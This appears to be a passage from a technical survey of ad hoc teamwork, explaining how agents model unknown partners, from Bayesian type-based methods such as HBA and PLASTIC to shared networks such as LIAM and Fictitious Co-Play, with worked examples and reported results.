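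Their first algorithm targets *stationary* opponents, whose action probabilities never change. Agents running it first signal by repeating one action for a fixed number of rounds and then repeating a different one. A stationary opponent is very unlikely to do this by chance. If each half lasts ten rounds, even one who chooses between the two actions with equal probability would produce a given signal only about once in a million attempts. The algorithm then plays a best response if all the others are stationary. If some appear to be running the same algorithm, it tries to coordinate with them, and if that fails it switches to a safe strategy.

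The games tested required little computation. A four-player game with three actions per player ran for 200,000 rounds in under a second. The players know all the payoffs in advance, so the ego agent only has to estimate how often a stationary opponent takes each action and choose the reply with the highest expected payoff. In a game like Overcooked, finding a best response would still take many training steps, even if the agent knew its partner was stationary.

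The stationary class is also much broader than a type whose members all need the same response. A driver who keeps left 70 per cent of the time and one who keeps left 30 per cent of the time are both stationary, but they need opposite responses. The members of this class share a method for finding the response.

The designer still has to choose the right target class. An agent that assumes its opponent is stationary will always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it earns about 2 per round against Tit-for-Tat when it could earn 3. Powers and colleagues developed more algorithms for opponents that react to a limited stretch of past play.

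### Learning the classes during play

Chakraborty and Stone removed the need for a fixed list of target strategies. Their algorithm assumes only that the opponent's choice depends on the last k rounds. Each round of a game with two actions per player has four possible outcomes, so there are 4ᵏ possible recent histories, or 64 when k is 3. The algorithm records what the opponent does after each history it has seen. For the others, it assumes that the opponent will do whatever is best for the ego agent. This optimistic assumption leads it to try unseen histories, and it revises its plan as it observes the opponent's actual choices.

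They tested it in the Prisoner's Dilemma with k set to 3. One opponent cooperated only if the ego agent had cooperated in all three previous rounds. Against this opponent, the algorithm took about 55 rounds to learn to keep cooperating. A more lenient opponent required only one cooperative move in the last three rounds. After about ten rounds against it, the algorithm had learned to defect twice and then cooperate once, which earns payoffs of 4, 4 and 3.

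In Chicken, it also learned to exploit two opponents that were themselves learning, earning 4 against each while the opponent earned 2. That is a success for a selfish player, but the total of 6 is the same as if both players had yielded and earned 3 each. We can therefore infer little from such results about how well the algorithm would help a team.

Assuming limited memory has a drawback too, since a memory of ten rounds would mean more than a million histories. A shared goal also does not make every partner learnable. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) later gave impossibility results for learning to cooperate with partners who adapt in repeated games.

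A second version of Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm stores and reuses its models. It spends 20 rounds building a rough model of each new opponent, then looks for the closest stored model. If the match is good enough, it combines the two and plays another 80 rounds, then checks whether the match still holds before updating the store. In tests against 20 opponents in a row, each using a strategy chosen at random from four, the algorithm earned more on average than an agent using any one of those strategies.

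This also offers a way round the grim trigger problem. The ego agent cannot start again with a player it has provoked, but it can use what it learned with the next player of the same type. To do so, it must either recognise the new player's type without provoking that player or know that the player comes from the same group.

When an agent reuses what it has learned, recognising opponents can take more rounds in total than learning their strategies. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 opponents like the strict one above. Learning each from scratch, at 55 rounds apiece, would take 55,000 rounds. If 20 rounds were always enough to recognise the strategy again, learning it once and recognising it 999 times would take 20,035 rounds, all but 55 of them for recognition.

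## Types as hypotheses and libraries of responses, 2010 to 2017

In the repeated games described above, an agent often had dozens of rounds to work out what another player was doing. A robot that joins an unfamiliar football team for one match has less time, and its teammates' behaviour is far more complicated. In 2010, Stone and colleagues made this a research problem by calling for an agent that could "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. Their opening example is a group of strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist. Someone has to call an ambulance and someone has to check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training.

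Stone and colleagues use three slot machines to illustrate how an agent can help a teammate that its designer cannot change, perhaps because the teammate is an old system or belongs to someone else. One agent knows what each machine pays on average. Its teammate doesn't know this, can use only the two worse machines, and always picks the one that has paid best so far. The agents take turns and share the winnings. The informed agent sometimes earns the team more by playing a worse machine, because its teammate sees the result and may choose better afterwards.

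In that example, the informed agent knows its teammate's rule in advance. For unknown teammates, the toolbox that Stone and colleagues proposed has to start from a list of situations the agent may face. They expected researchers to begin with short lists and lengthen them. Their test lets the agent know the pool of possible teammates, or at least some limits on it, such as a top speed, but not which teammates it will get. Type-based methods follow much the same plan, using a set of hypothetical partners as the list.

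### Updating beliefs about a partner

John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to analyse games in which some players lack information that others have. Each player has one of several types, which determines its payoffs and behaviour, and everyone knows how likely each type is. An agent that has just met its partner has no reason to know these probabilities, so Albrecht and colleagues treat the true types and their probabilities as unknown and have the agent work with guesses.

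They analyse an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had published in 2013. In HBA, a type is a program that takes everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each action the partner might take next. The program may be a fixed rule or may itself learn. HBA works as follows:

1. Before play, the designer supplies a set of types and a *prior*, which is a starting probability for each.
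2. After each of the partner's actions, the ego agent updates these probabilities. The result is its belief.
3. The ego agent works out the expected return of each action open to it, giving each type as much weight as the belief does, and takes the best.

The update uses Bayes' theorem. Write θ for a type, H for the history so far and P(θ) for the prior. Then

Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) P(θ′)

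where the sum runs over all the hypothesised types θ′. The likelihood L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities that type θ gave to the actions the partner actually took.

Suppose there are two types. The first plays A with probability 0.8 and otherwise B, while the second plays A with probability 0.3. The prior is 0.5 for each, and the partner plays A, A, B:

| Partner's action | Likelihood, first type | Likelihood, second type | Belief in first type |
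|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| A | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.67 |

The last figure is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.063). The ego agent now expects another A with probability 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.64.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the probabilities HBA gives to all future play eventually come as close to the true ones as we like, provided that the partner keeps the same type throughout, that type is in the hypothesised set, and its prior is not zero. The proof extends a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer, but gives no upper limit on how long the predictions take to get that close.

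An agent can predict its partner's behaviour correctly without identifying the partner's type. In one of their examples, a partner cooperates as long as the ego agent cooperated in the previous round. If the ego agent defects, the partner may switch to defecting permanently, with probability 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for another. After the switch, both types behave identically, so the agent cannot learn from further play which type it faces, but the same response suits both. The distinction would matter again only with a new partner who had not yet switched.

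### Planning against several types at once

To choose an action, HBA weighs everything the partner might do. The value of action a is

E(a) = Σ Pr(θ | H) Σ P(b | H, θ) Q(a, b)

where the first sum runs over types and the second over the partner's possible actions b. Q(a, b) is the immediate reward when the two agents play a and b, plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. HBA also updates the belief at every imagined step. The plan therefore includes the benefit of finding out what the partner is like, and the algorithm needs no separate rule for exploring.

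*An Analysis Framework for Ad Hoc Teamwork Tasks* (Barrett and Stone, 2012) illustrates this with a small game. Two agents each choose one of two actions and score only if their choices match. The teammate either always chooses the first action or copies the ego agent's previous action. Suppose the two types are equally likely, matching on the first action scores 0.5 and matching on the second scores 1, and the ego agent has just played the first.

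If the ego agent stays with the first action for ten rounds, it scores 5. It could instead play the second action twice as an experiment. The first try scores 0 with either teammate. The second scores 1 with the copier, who has now followed, and 0 with the other, which identifies the teammate. Over the ten rounds the agent scores 9 with the copier and 4 with the other, an average of 6.5. A planner that looks ahead four rounds or fewer would calculate no gain from the experiment, because the benefit comes too late.

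Looking further ahead takes much more computation. Two agents with two actions each can play five rounds in 4⁵, or 1,024, ways. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions per round and can play five rounds in over 95 trillion ways. Albrecht and colleagues state that the computation grows exponentially in factors such as the number of players, actions and states, and they recommend examining a random sample of possible futures in complex tasks. HBA thus avoids training a response for each partner, but the agent has to compute its response afresh during play.

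The prior can also have a lasting effect on the return. Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA in 78 two-player games with ten hypothesised types, one of them correct. HBA often found the correct type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20, but the choice of prior still affected its payoffs much later. The opening moves influenced how an adaptive opponent played later, and a planner that did not look far enough ahead could not undo this. Priors that favoured types with which HBA could earn a high payoff consistently led to higher payoffs than equal priors did.

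### Partners who change type

The guarantee of correct predictions fails if the partner changes type during play. Suppose one hypothesised type always plays A and the other always plays B, and the partner picks one of these types at random each round. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has likelihood 0 because it never plays one of them. The formula then divides 0 by 0, and the belief is undefined.

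Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the probabilities across rounds instead of multiplying them. In this example, the sum correctly settles on a half for each type. But it can mislead the agent about a partner who never changes. If the partner is always the first type in the table above, which plays A 80 per cent of the time, the agent's belief in that type settles at about 0.64 with sums but approaches 1 with products. The sum is certain to converge to the right probabilities only if, on average, the types eventually stop choosing the same actions and stop acting at random.

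Both versions treat each teammate separately, so the ego agent cannot learn that two teammates never have the same type. A third version keeps one belief for every combination of types, which solves this but takes more computation. With three teammates and four types each, the ego agent must track 64 combinations instead of 12 beliefs.

When partners change only between games, the agent can return part of the way to its prior after each game. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, use the rule

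new belief = s × old belief + (1 − s) × prior

where s is the probability that the next game is against the same opponent. With three types, equal priors and s at 0.9, a belief of 0.99 falls to about 0.92. A type that had fallen to 0 rises to about 0.03, so new evidence can revive it.

They tested the rule on a small grid where the learner could collect a reward of 5 or 10. A friendly opponent let it reach the 10, a hostile one blocked the way, and the two alternated every ten games. After about 100 games, the learner was collecting 10 from the friendly opponent and 5 from the hostile one. A similar learner with a single model of its opponents usually collected 5 with both. However, the researchers had programmed their learner to expect a change after about ten games. An agent that did not know the schedule would have to guess a value for s. Too high a value would make it slow to react to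 a new partner, and too low a value would make it keep forgetting the current one.

### What happens when every hypothesis is wrong

Even if a partner matches none of the hypothesised types, the ego agent may still finish its task. In another of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, a partner plays L, R, L, R and so on. The ego agent hypothesises that the partner either always plays R or repeats L, R, R. Each hypothesis is wrong about half the time. But if the task is finished as soon as both agents choose the same action, the ego agent finishes it by the second move, because both hypotheses correctly predict R for that move.

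If the ego agent has only one hypothesis, that its partner plays R, L, R, L, it chooses the wrong action every time and never finishes, even though it expects every move to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types *critical* if it can trap the agent in this way.

They compare HBA with an ideal agent that always knows the partner's true type, and prove four guarantees. The first three require that the set of types is not critical:

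- If the ideal agent has some chance of finishing the task, so does HBA, as long as HBA takes only actions that really could lead to the finish.
- If the ideal agent is certain to finish, so is HBA, as long as it enters only states that the ideal agent might enter.
- HBA is at least as likely to finish as the ideal agent if it takes only actions that the ideal agent might take and does not discount later rewards.
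- HBA is just as likely to finish within any given number of steps if a *probabilistic bisimulation* links the two agents' games. This means that we can sort the states into groups so that both games move from group to group with the same probabilities.

These conditions can hold even when the agent's description of its partner is wrong, as long as that description leads to suitable actions. This supports generalising by type, because a response can work for partners whom its type describes badly. But a designer can check the conditions only by comparing the hypotheses with the true types, which an agent facing a stranger does not know. The guarantees also cover only whether the agent finishes the task and in how many steps, not how many points it loses in a task like the four-corner game.

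An agent can get some warning during play that all its hypotheses are wrong, but not from its belief, which only measures how likely they are relative to each other. Suppose the agent considers the two types from before, which play A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, but its partner plays A exactly half the time. After 100 rounds with 50 As, the odds are about 800,000 to 1 in favour of the second type, so the agent is almost certain of a wrong hypothesis. It can detect the error by comparing the 50 As with the 30 or so expected from that type, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

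Albrecht and colleagues' test checks a hypothesised type directly. The agent uses the type to generate many sequences of actions that the partner might have taken in the same situations, then scores these and the real actions for how well they fit the hypothesis. The scores of the generated sequences show how much variation to expect by chance. If the real actions would be very unusual under the hypothesis, the agent rejects it. It can then try other types or fall back on a safe strategy, such as one that guarantees the security value.

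When partners' action probabilities changed at random from round to round, the test's accuracy was often close to 100 per cent, given a well-chosen set of scores. Each step took less than 10 milliseconds, even with 20 possible actions. The test was much less reliable at rejecting wrong hypotheses about partners who react to the ego agent. As with grim trigger, watching the partner cannot reveal an error about how it would respond to a move that the ego agent never makes. The test rejected more of the wrong hypotheses when the ego agent acted at random, but a teammate can rarely do that for long without hurting the team's results.

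### One type with adjustable settings

Another way to cover more partners is to add more types to the list. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, point out that this can be wasteful because many behaviours have numerical settings, such as how quickly a partner learns or how often it tries something new. If each type is a fixed program, the ego agent needs a separate copy for every combination of settings it considers. Three settings with ten values each would require 1,000 copies, and the agent would have to run all of them after every action.

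Their method keeps one copy of each type, with an estimate of its settings. After each observation, the agent chooses some of the types, revises their estimates to better fit the partner's actions, and then updates its belief over all the types as usual. It can choose the types it currently believes most likely, or those whose estimates it expects to change most. Either choice risks neglecting the true type, so the agent sometimes picks others.

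Revising the estimate of a partner's learning rate partway through an interaction can be awkward, because what the partner has learned so far depends on that rate. The ego agent may have to replay the whole history to work out what a partner with the new rate would know.

In a grid task where agents cooperate to collect items, the method completed the task much more often than an agent that guessed the settings at random. Revising the estimate for a single type after each observation was enough. For the drivers on the narrow road, one type with an adjustable probability of keeping left would cover every driver who ignores the other car when choosing a side. The designer would still have to think of a driver who copies the other car's last move, and supply that behaviour as another type.

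### Learning types from past teammates

According to Albrecht and colleagues, experts can write types, a program can generate them from the task description, or a learning algorithm can extract them from records of past behaviour. Samuel Barrett, Peter Stone and others used two tasks to develop the third approach in a family of methods called PLASTIC.

The first task was pursuit. Four predators move around a grid and try to surround a prey that moves at random. The ego agent controls one predator. Barrett and Stone describe four kinds of teammate:

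- *Greedy* predators head for the nearest free cell next to the prey and do little to avoid obstacles.
- *Greedy probabilistic* predators do the same but sometimes take a longer route.
- *Teammate-aware* predators divide the cells around the prey among the team, so that the predator with the farthest to go has as short a journey as possible.
- *Probabilistic destinations* predators spread out in a circle around the prey and gradually tighten it.

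In one version of the task, the ego agent knows these four behaviours but must work out which one its teammates follow. PLASTIC-Model keeps a belief over models of its teammates and uses those models to plan its moves, much as HBA does. The Learning Agents Research Group at the University of Texas at Austin compared it with an agent called Match, which behaves as its teammates do. Match is a sensible baseline because it would fit into a team that works well. But if all four predators are greedy, two of them may head for the same cell, and an agent that can predict this should go to a different cell.

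Those four models came from experts. Barrett, Stone and colleagues (2013) instead had the agent learn its models from past teammates, and tested it with more than 40 unknown teams, which other people had written without planning for them to work with strangers. The pursuit experiments therefore tested the agent with partners outside its library, since it had to use what it had learned from some teams to predict others. Barrett and colleagues also developed TwoStageTransfer, which can improve the results by combining the older data with a few observations of the current teammates.

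Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues state in *Making friends on the fly* that PLASTIC depends on new teammates being somewhat similar to past ones. Programs written for the pursuit task are likely to have much in common, because there are only so many sensible ways to surround a prey. The pursuit tests therefore don't show that models of past partners would transfer as well in a task with many arbitrary conventions, like Hanabi.

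### One stored response for each past team

Planning during play was practical in pursuit but not in simulated football, where positions and speeds vary continuously and each decision has uncertain results. Barrett and Stone (2015), in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, therefore introduced PLASTIC-Policy, which does most of its computation before play. For every past team, the agent learns a policy for playing with that team and a model of how the team moves. With a new team, it compares the players' movements with each model and uses the policy for the closest match.

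The researchers used half a football pitch. In the small version, two attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper. In the full version, four attackers faced five defenders, including the goalkeeper. The ego agent controlled one attacker and chose among high-level moves such as shooting, dribbling or passing to a particular teammate. Its teammates came from seven existing programs, six of which had competed in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league.

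The agent played 100,000 practice games with each of the seven teams. A game could last up to 50 seconds of simulated time, so practice could total 58 days per team and over a year for all seven. The simulator ran faster than real time, which helps explain how the researchers could run so many games.

To choose a policy, PLASTIC-Policy updates its belief more cautiously than Bayes' theorem would. If a model gave probability P to what the team just did, the agent multiplies that model's weight by

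1 − 0.1 × (1 − P)

and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Even a completely wrong prediction costs a model only a tenth of its weight. In the earlier example, where the partner plays A, A, B, this rule would give the first type a belief of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The agent needs more evidence, but it will not rule out a useful policy after one unexpected move. Since the past teams are never exact copies of a new one, such moves are to be expected.

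Barrett and Stone ran 1,000 trials, each with a team chosen at random from the seven. They compared PLASTIC-Policy with five alternatives:

- *Correct Policy* knew which team it had and used the matching policy.
- *Random Policy* picked one of the seven policies at random.
- *Combined Policy* was a single policy trained on the pooled data from all seven teams.
- *Bandit* chose policies by trial and error, using only whether the team scored.
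- *Down One* left the ego agent out, so the team played one attacker short.

PLASTIC-Policy soon scored as often as Correct Policy in both versions. It outscored Combined Policy throughout the small version and after the third game in the full one. Bandit learned much more slowly. After 100 games it was scoring in 37.7 per cent of games in the small version and 34.1 per cent in the full one. Down One scored in 19 and 29 per cent of games, respectively.

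PLASTIC-Policy could update its belief after every action, whereas Bandit had only one result per game to learn from, and a good attack can easily fail by chance. But the four-corner game showed that partners who look alike may need different responses. Because PLASTIC-Policy relies only on how a team moves, it could go on using an unsuitable policy with such a team. Bandit evaluates policies by their results, so repeated failures to score would eventually lower its estimate of that policy.

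Choosing the right policy helped only modestly in the full version. All the methods that included the ego agent scored in about 30 to 38 per cent of games, so even perfect knowledge of the team added at most eight goals per 100 games. A policy trained for the wrong team was still useful, which suggests that much of what the agent had learned about attacking applied to any of the seven teams.

This experiment tests whether PLASTIC-Policy can quickly recognise a familiar team. The agent did not know which team it had joined, but it had practised with all the possible teams, so the results do not show how it copes with partners outside its library. Combined Policy was also a fairly weak generalist, because its inputs described only the current positions on the pitch and it could not use earlier play to tell the teams apart. Researchers later trained networks with memory that could do so.

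PLASTIC-Policy nonetheless changes how the amount of training grows. If one response takes g practice games to train, separate responses for N partners take N × g games, while a library for K types takes K × g, however many partners there are. Suppose 1,000 new teams appear, each close enough to one of the seven for its policy to work well. Seven responses would take 700,000 practice games, while separate responses for all the new teams would take 100 million. Only a new type would require another 100,000 games. The agent still has to recognise each new team, and someone still has to find past teams that represent the ones to come. The library also grows faster than it has to if past teams that need the same response each get their own entry, so grouping similar teams would slow its growth.

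### Mixing stored responses by belief

PLASTIC requires access to the full state of the game and its teammates' actions. Later methods relaxed one requirement or the other. One predecessor of RecBayes needed neither, but experts had to build a table describing every state and observation. Its largest test had 4,831 states, and computing a best response took up to 12 hours.

Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, replaced the table with a neural network. For each known combination of team and task, the agent trains a response and records its own observations and actions as it does so. The network then learns to tell from such a record which combination it came from. During play, it produces a fresh set of probabilities after every step, and the agent mixes its stored responses accordingly:

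π(a) = Σ p(k) πₖ(a)

Here p(k) is the probability of combination k, and πₖ(a) is the probability that its stored response would take action a. If the network gives one combination a probability of 0.9, that combination's stored response has nine-tenths of the weight in the agent's choice of action.

This is cheaper than planning but can lead to worse choices when the agent is unsure. In the single-choice version of the four-corner game, suppose the partner goes to A with probability 0.55 and to B with probability 0.45. Matching the partner at either corner scores 10, choosing the other of the two scores 0, and going to C or D scores 6 with either partner. The three ways of using the same belief give different results:

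| How the agent uses its belief | Where it goes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plans against both types, as HBA does | C or D | 6 |
| Uses the response to the likelier type, as PLASTIC-Policy does | A | 5.5 |
| Mixes the two responses, as RecBayes does | A 55% of the time, B 45% | 5.05 |

Going to C or D is not a best response to either partner, so a library of best responses to these two leaves it out. The difference disappears once the agent is certain which partner it has, so its importance depends on how quickly the agent can find out and how harmful its mistakes are in the meantime.

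Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes on pursuit and on a foraging task, using grids with up to 970,200 states. The agent saw only a five-by-five area around itself. Teams followed one of three strategies, and the tasks differed in the direction from which each member had to approach a target. The figures below are the average numbers of steps needed to finish on the larger grid, where lower is better. The "informed agent" knows the team and task from the start and uses the matching stored response:

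| What the agent must identify | Original teammate | Informed agent | RecBayes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: task | 9.3 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 411.8 |
| Foraging: team | 11.5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 230.2 |
| Foraging: both | 10.3 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 339.0 |
| Pursuit: task | 12.1 | 17.5 | 78.7 | 457.7 |
| Pursuit: team | 42.2 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 271.1 |
| Pursuit: both | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 353.0 |

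These results are for one of the two learning algorithms tested. On a rescaled measure where random actions score 0 and the original teammate scores 1, RecBayes scored above 0.9, which the paper calls near-optimal, in 10 of 12 settings with this algorithm and 11 of 12 with the other.

The scale is generous because random actions take so many steps. In pursuit with an unknown task, RecBayes scored 0.85 even though it took more than six times as many steps as the original teammate. The standard deviation was 186 steps, so a few very long episodes may account for much of the average.

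The table separates the loss from imperfect stored responses from the loss from not knowing the task or team. In foraging with an unknown task, the informed agent took 24 more steps than the original teammate, so the stored responses were far from the best possible. Not knowing the task added another 33 steps. When only the team was unknown, RecBayes lost about four steps in foraging and one in pursuit, even though the network identified teams more slowly than tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that certainty about the task matters more than certainty about the team. A likely reason is that the three team strategies call for similar responses, in which case a smaller library might have done almost as well.

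RecBayes has no response for a new kind of team. The 2025 paper covers only known teams and tasks, and the published version of *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that human teammates do not come from a finite list of known types. The network's probabilities add up to 1 across the combinations of team and task it has learned, so they cannot show that a team matches none of them. To add a team, the designer must train a response for each task the team might perform, record the play and retrain the network. Three teams and five tasks make 15 combinations, and a fourth team would add five more.

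## One network for many partners, from 2018

In a library like PLASTIC-Policy's, each stored response has its own network, so an agent with responses to seven football teams has learned to dribble separately for each team. Researchers can avoid this repetition by training one network for all the partners, with a single set of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed during play, so the network can treat two partners differently only if its inputs or memory differ between them.

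In one common design, a second network infers a description of the current partner from recent play, and the policy takes that description as an extra input. A simpler design gives the policy a memory and trains it with a large population of partners, without specifying what the memory should store.

### A vector in place of a type

In 2018, several groups published networks that compress a record of an agent's behaviour into a *vector*, a list of numbers of fixed length. Papoudakis and two colleagues used such a vector to guide a policy. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called their method Local Information Agent Modelling, or LIAM. It works as follows:

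1. An *encoder* reads the ego agent's own observations and actions so far and produces a vector, z. The encoder is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries information forward from one step to the next.
2. A *decoder* tries to reconstruct from z what the partner is observing and doing at that moment.
3. The policy receives z together with the ego agent's current observation, and learns from reward in the usual way.

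The decoder needs the partner's true observations and actions to learn from, but only during training. The designer then discards it, and the agent plays using nothing but its own observations. At each step, the encoder and decoder try to reduce

error = (predicted observation − true observation)² − log(probability given to the true action)

The last term adds 0.11 to the error if the decoder gave the partner's actual action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1. Training to reduce this error therefore makes the vector hold whatever helps predict the partner. The reward trains the policy but not the encoder.

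One of the test games shows the vector changing during play. Two agents each have to reach a landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they have to exchange messages. In one episode the ego agent was red. The decoder's output was at first about the same for all three colours. By step 7 it favoured blue, and the agent was heading for the blue landmark. The agent kept sending different messages and observing how its partner reacted, and after about ten steps it turned towards the red landmark. Over many episodes, the decoder identified both the agent's colour and the partner's action more than 90 per cent of the time after ten steps.

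Papoudakis and colleagues made ten partner policies for each of three tasks. Only one of the tasks was fully cooperative. They compared LIAM with an agent whose encoder received the partner's observations and actions even during play, and with a recurrent policy that had no model of its partner. In all three tasks, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the better-informed agent than to those of the recurrent policy.

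They also trained a classifier to identify which of the ten policies the agent was facing and fed the result to the agent's own policy, which is close to the type-based approach. This did nearly as well as LIAM in the colour game, where the partners used clearly different messages. In the other two tasks, the classifier could not tell the partners apart, and returns were lower. LIAM does not need to identify its partner. An agent that knows what its partner can see and is about to do may be able to respond well, even if two or three of the ten policies fit equally well.

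The agents met the same ten policies in training and testing, so these results do not show how well LIAM performs with unseen partners. LIAM also gets no information about a partner whose actions never affect what the ego agent observes. In that case, the encoder can only learn a description of the average partner.

ODITS, the method in *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), trains the vector to help predict the team's future return instead of the teammates' actions. During training, one encoder computes the vector from the whole state and everything the teammates do, while another learns to estimate it from the ego agent's limited view. On the narrow road, such a vector could leave out whether a driver flashes their lights, because flashing doesn't affect the score. It would still separate the 51 per cent driver from the 99 per cent driver,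 because they lead to different returns, even though the same response suits both.

Gu and colleagues picked 15 distinct teammate policies, trained ODITS with eight of them and tested it with the other seven. In a pursuit game where at least two predators had to strike the same prey together, ODITS caught the most prey in teams of two, four and eight. Three type-based methods, including PLASTIC, came next. They were at a disadvantage because they normally rely on seeing the whole grid and here saw only part of it.

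The same experiments included a network that learned from play with all the teammates but ignored the differences between them. In teams of four and eight predators, it did worse than an agent that moved at random. But in a second game, where agents put out fires and construct buildings, it beat all three type-based methods. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can finish a building alone but can't catch prey alone. If that is right, an agent can do well without considering who its partner is when the task needs little coordination, and a designer who tests only on such tasks will learn little about adapting to partners.

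*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MeLIBA, a method that also gives the policy a measure of how uncertain the description is. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the vector, and together these form a belief about the partner. Some of the numbers describe the partner's lasting character, and others describe its current mental state, such as how often it has seen the ego agent cooperate.

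A policy that receives a belief can learn to hedge because it trains while still uncertain about its partner. In the four-corner game, for example, it could learn to go to C or D when its partner might go to A or B. A library of best responses leaves out this safe choice.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested MeLIBA in a game where two agents take coloured coins to matching banks. One hand-written partner collected only one colour, another collected only the other, and a third alternated. The ego agent does best by collecting whatever its partner leaves. MeLIBA scored 10.1, a recurrent policy that was not trained to predict its partner scored 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt scored 1.3. A version that received a random draw from the belief, with no measure of uncertainty, did as well as MeLIBA, so the gain in this game came from predicting the partner rather than from knowing how reliable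 the prediction was. As with LIAM, the test partners were the ones used in training.

### A memory and a large population

The recurrent policy that scored 7.7 is an example of the simpler design. Nothing in its training refers to types or asks it to predict anyone. It only has to maximise its average return over the population:

J(q) = Σ P(p) R(q, p)

where the sum runs over the partners p in the population and P(p) is how often each one appears. If remembering what a partner did earlier raises this average, training can lead the network to remember it.

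Fictitious Co-Play, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, applies this design to Overcooked. They first trained 32 partners by self-play. The partners differed only in their random initial weights, which was enough for them to settle on different conventions. The researchers kept three *checkpoints* of each partner, which are copies saved at different stages of training: one untrained, one that earned half the final reward, and one fully trained. This gave 96 partners from 32 training runs. Finally, they froze all 96 and trained one recurrent policy with partners drawn at random from them.

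The less skilled copies turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with three groups of test partners. In the last column, the researchers left out the earlier checkpoints but varied the partners' network designs:

| Test partner | All three checkpoints | Fully trained only | Fully trained, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
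| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier checkpoints, the agent had trained only with experts, never with a partner that stood still or left a pot half full. When the checkpoints were included, also varying the network designs brought no improvement.

Training with more partners improved scores up to about 32 partners. Paired with the program that imitates people, agents trained with 4, 8, 16 and 32 self-play partners delivered 8.4, 9.1, 10.2 and 10.6 soups. Agents trained with 64 and 128 partners delivered 10.4 and 10.8, and their differences from the 32-partner result are within the variation between training runs.

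One of the kitchens suggests why a few dozen partners might be enough. Its only route is a ring, and the players block each other unless they go around it in the same direction. If each training run is equally likely to settle on either direction, the chance that four partners all go the same way is one in eight. With 32 partners, the chance is about one in two billion.

Random runs cover much less of the range of possibilities in a game with many conventions. If the 120 versions of a Hanabi colour convention are equally likely, 32 runs would produce about 28 different ones on average, and it would take about 640 runs to see them all. The DeepMind researchers warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population. Later work tries to choose the partners more carefully so that the population is diverse.

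The researchers then tested the agent with 114 people recruited online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with an agent trained by self-play, one from a population that had trained together, or one trained with a program that imitates people. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

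These results showed that an agent could work well with people without any recordings of human play. They did not show how close it came to a best response for each person, because nobody had trained those best responses. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced GAMMA, in which a network learns from recorded play to generate new partners, and the ego agent trains with them. With new human players, GAMMA did significantly better than Fictitious Co-Play, and it did best when the generator also learned from human play. But the generator depends on the play it learns from. When that play came from a population that never used tomatoes, the generated partners did not use them either, and the resulting agent cooperated poorly with people.

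### What sharing saves

Sharing a network saves the most training when much of what the agent must learn is the same for every partner. In Overcooked, the agent has to fetch ingredients, fill a pot and carry a dish whoever its partner is. If these skills took 8 million steps to learn and adjusting to each partner took another 0.5 million, training separate responses to 32 partners would take 32 × 8.5 million, or 272 million steps. One network that learned the basics once would need 8 million + 32 × 0.5 million, or 24 million.

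These figures are invented, and they assume that learning about one partner does not disturb what the network has learned about another. A designer could also avoid most of the repetition by training the basics once, copying the network 32 times and adjusting each copy, but would still have to store 32 responses and choose between them.

The partners also have to be trained. In Fictitious Co-Play, each training run lasted a billion steps and took three to eight days on one graphics processor, with larger populations taking longer. Training the 32 partners took 32 billion steps, and training the agent that learned to play with all of them took one billion more.

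If we trained specialists instead, the 32 fully trained partners would need no new runs, because each already has a good response in a copy of itself. Training a separate response to each of the other 64 would take another 64 billion steps if each run were equally long, for a total of 96 billion. Sharing one network reduces the total to 33 billion, about a third, but nearly all of those steps go to producing the partners, which sharing doesn't reduce. The proportional reduction is larger if the partners already exist, as when researchers reuse a published set.

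### Teams that change size

An ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs, which is awkward if teammates come and go. Training a separate network for each team size would bring back the repeated training that sharing was supposed to avoid. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called GPL, which handles changing team sizes with a *graph neural network*. This kind of network treats agents as points and the relationships between them as links, and applies the same small networks to every point and every link.

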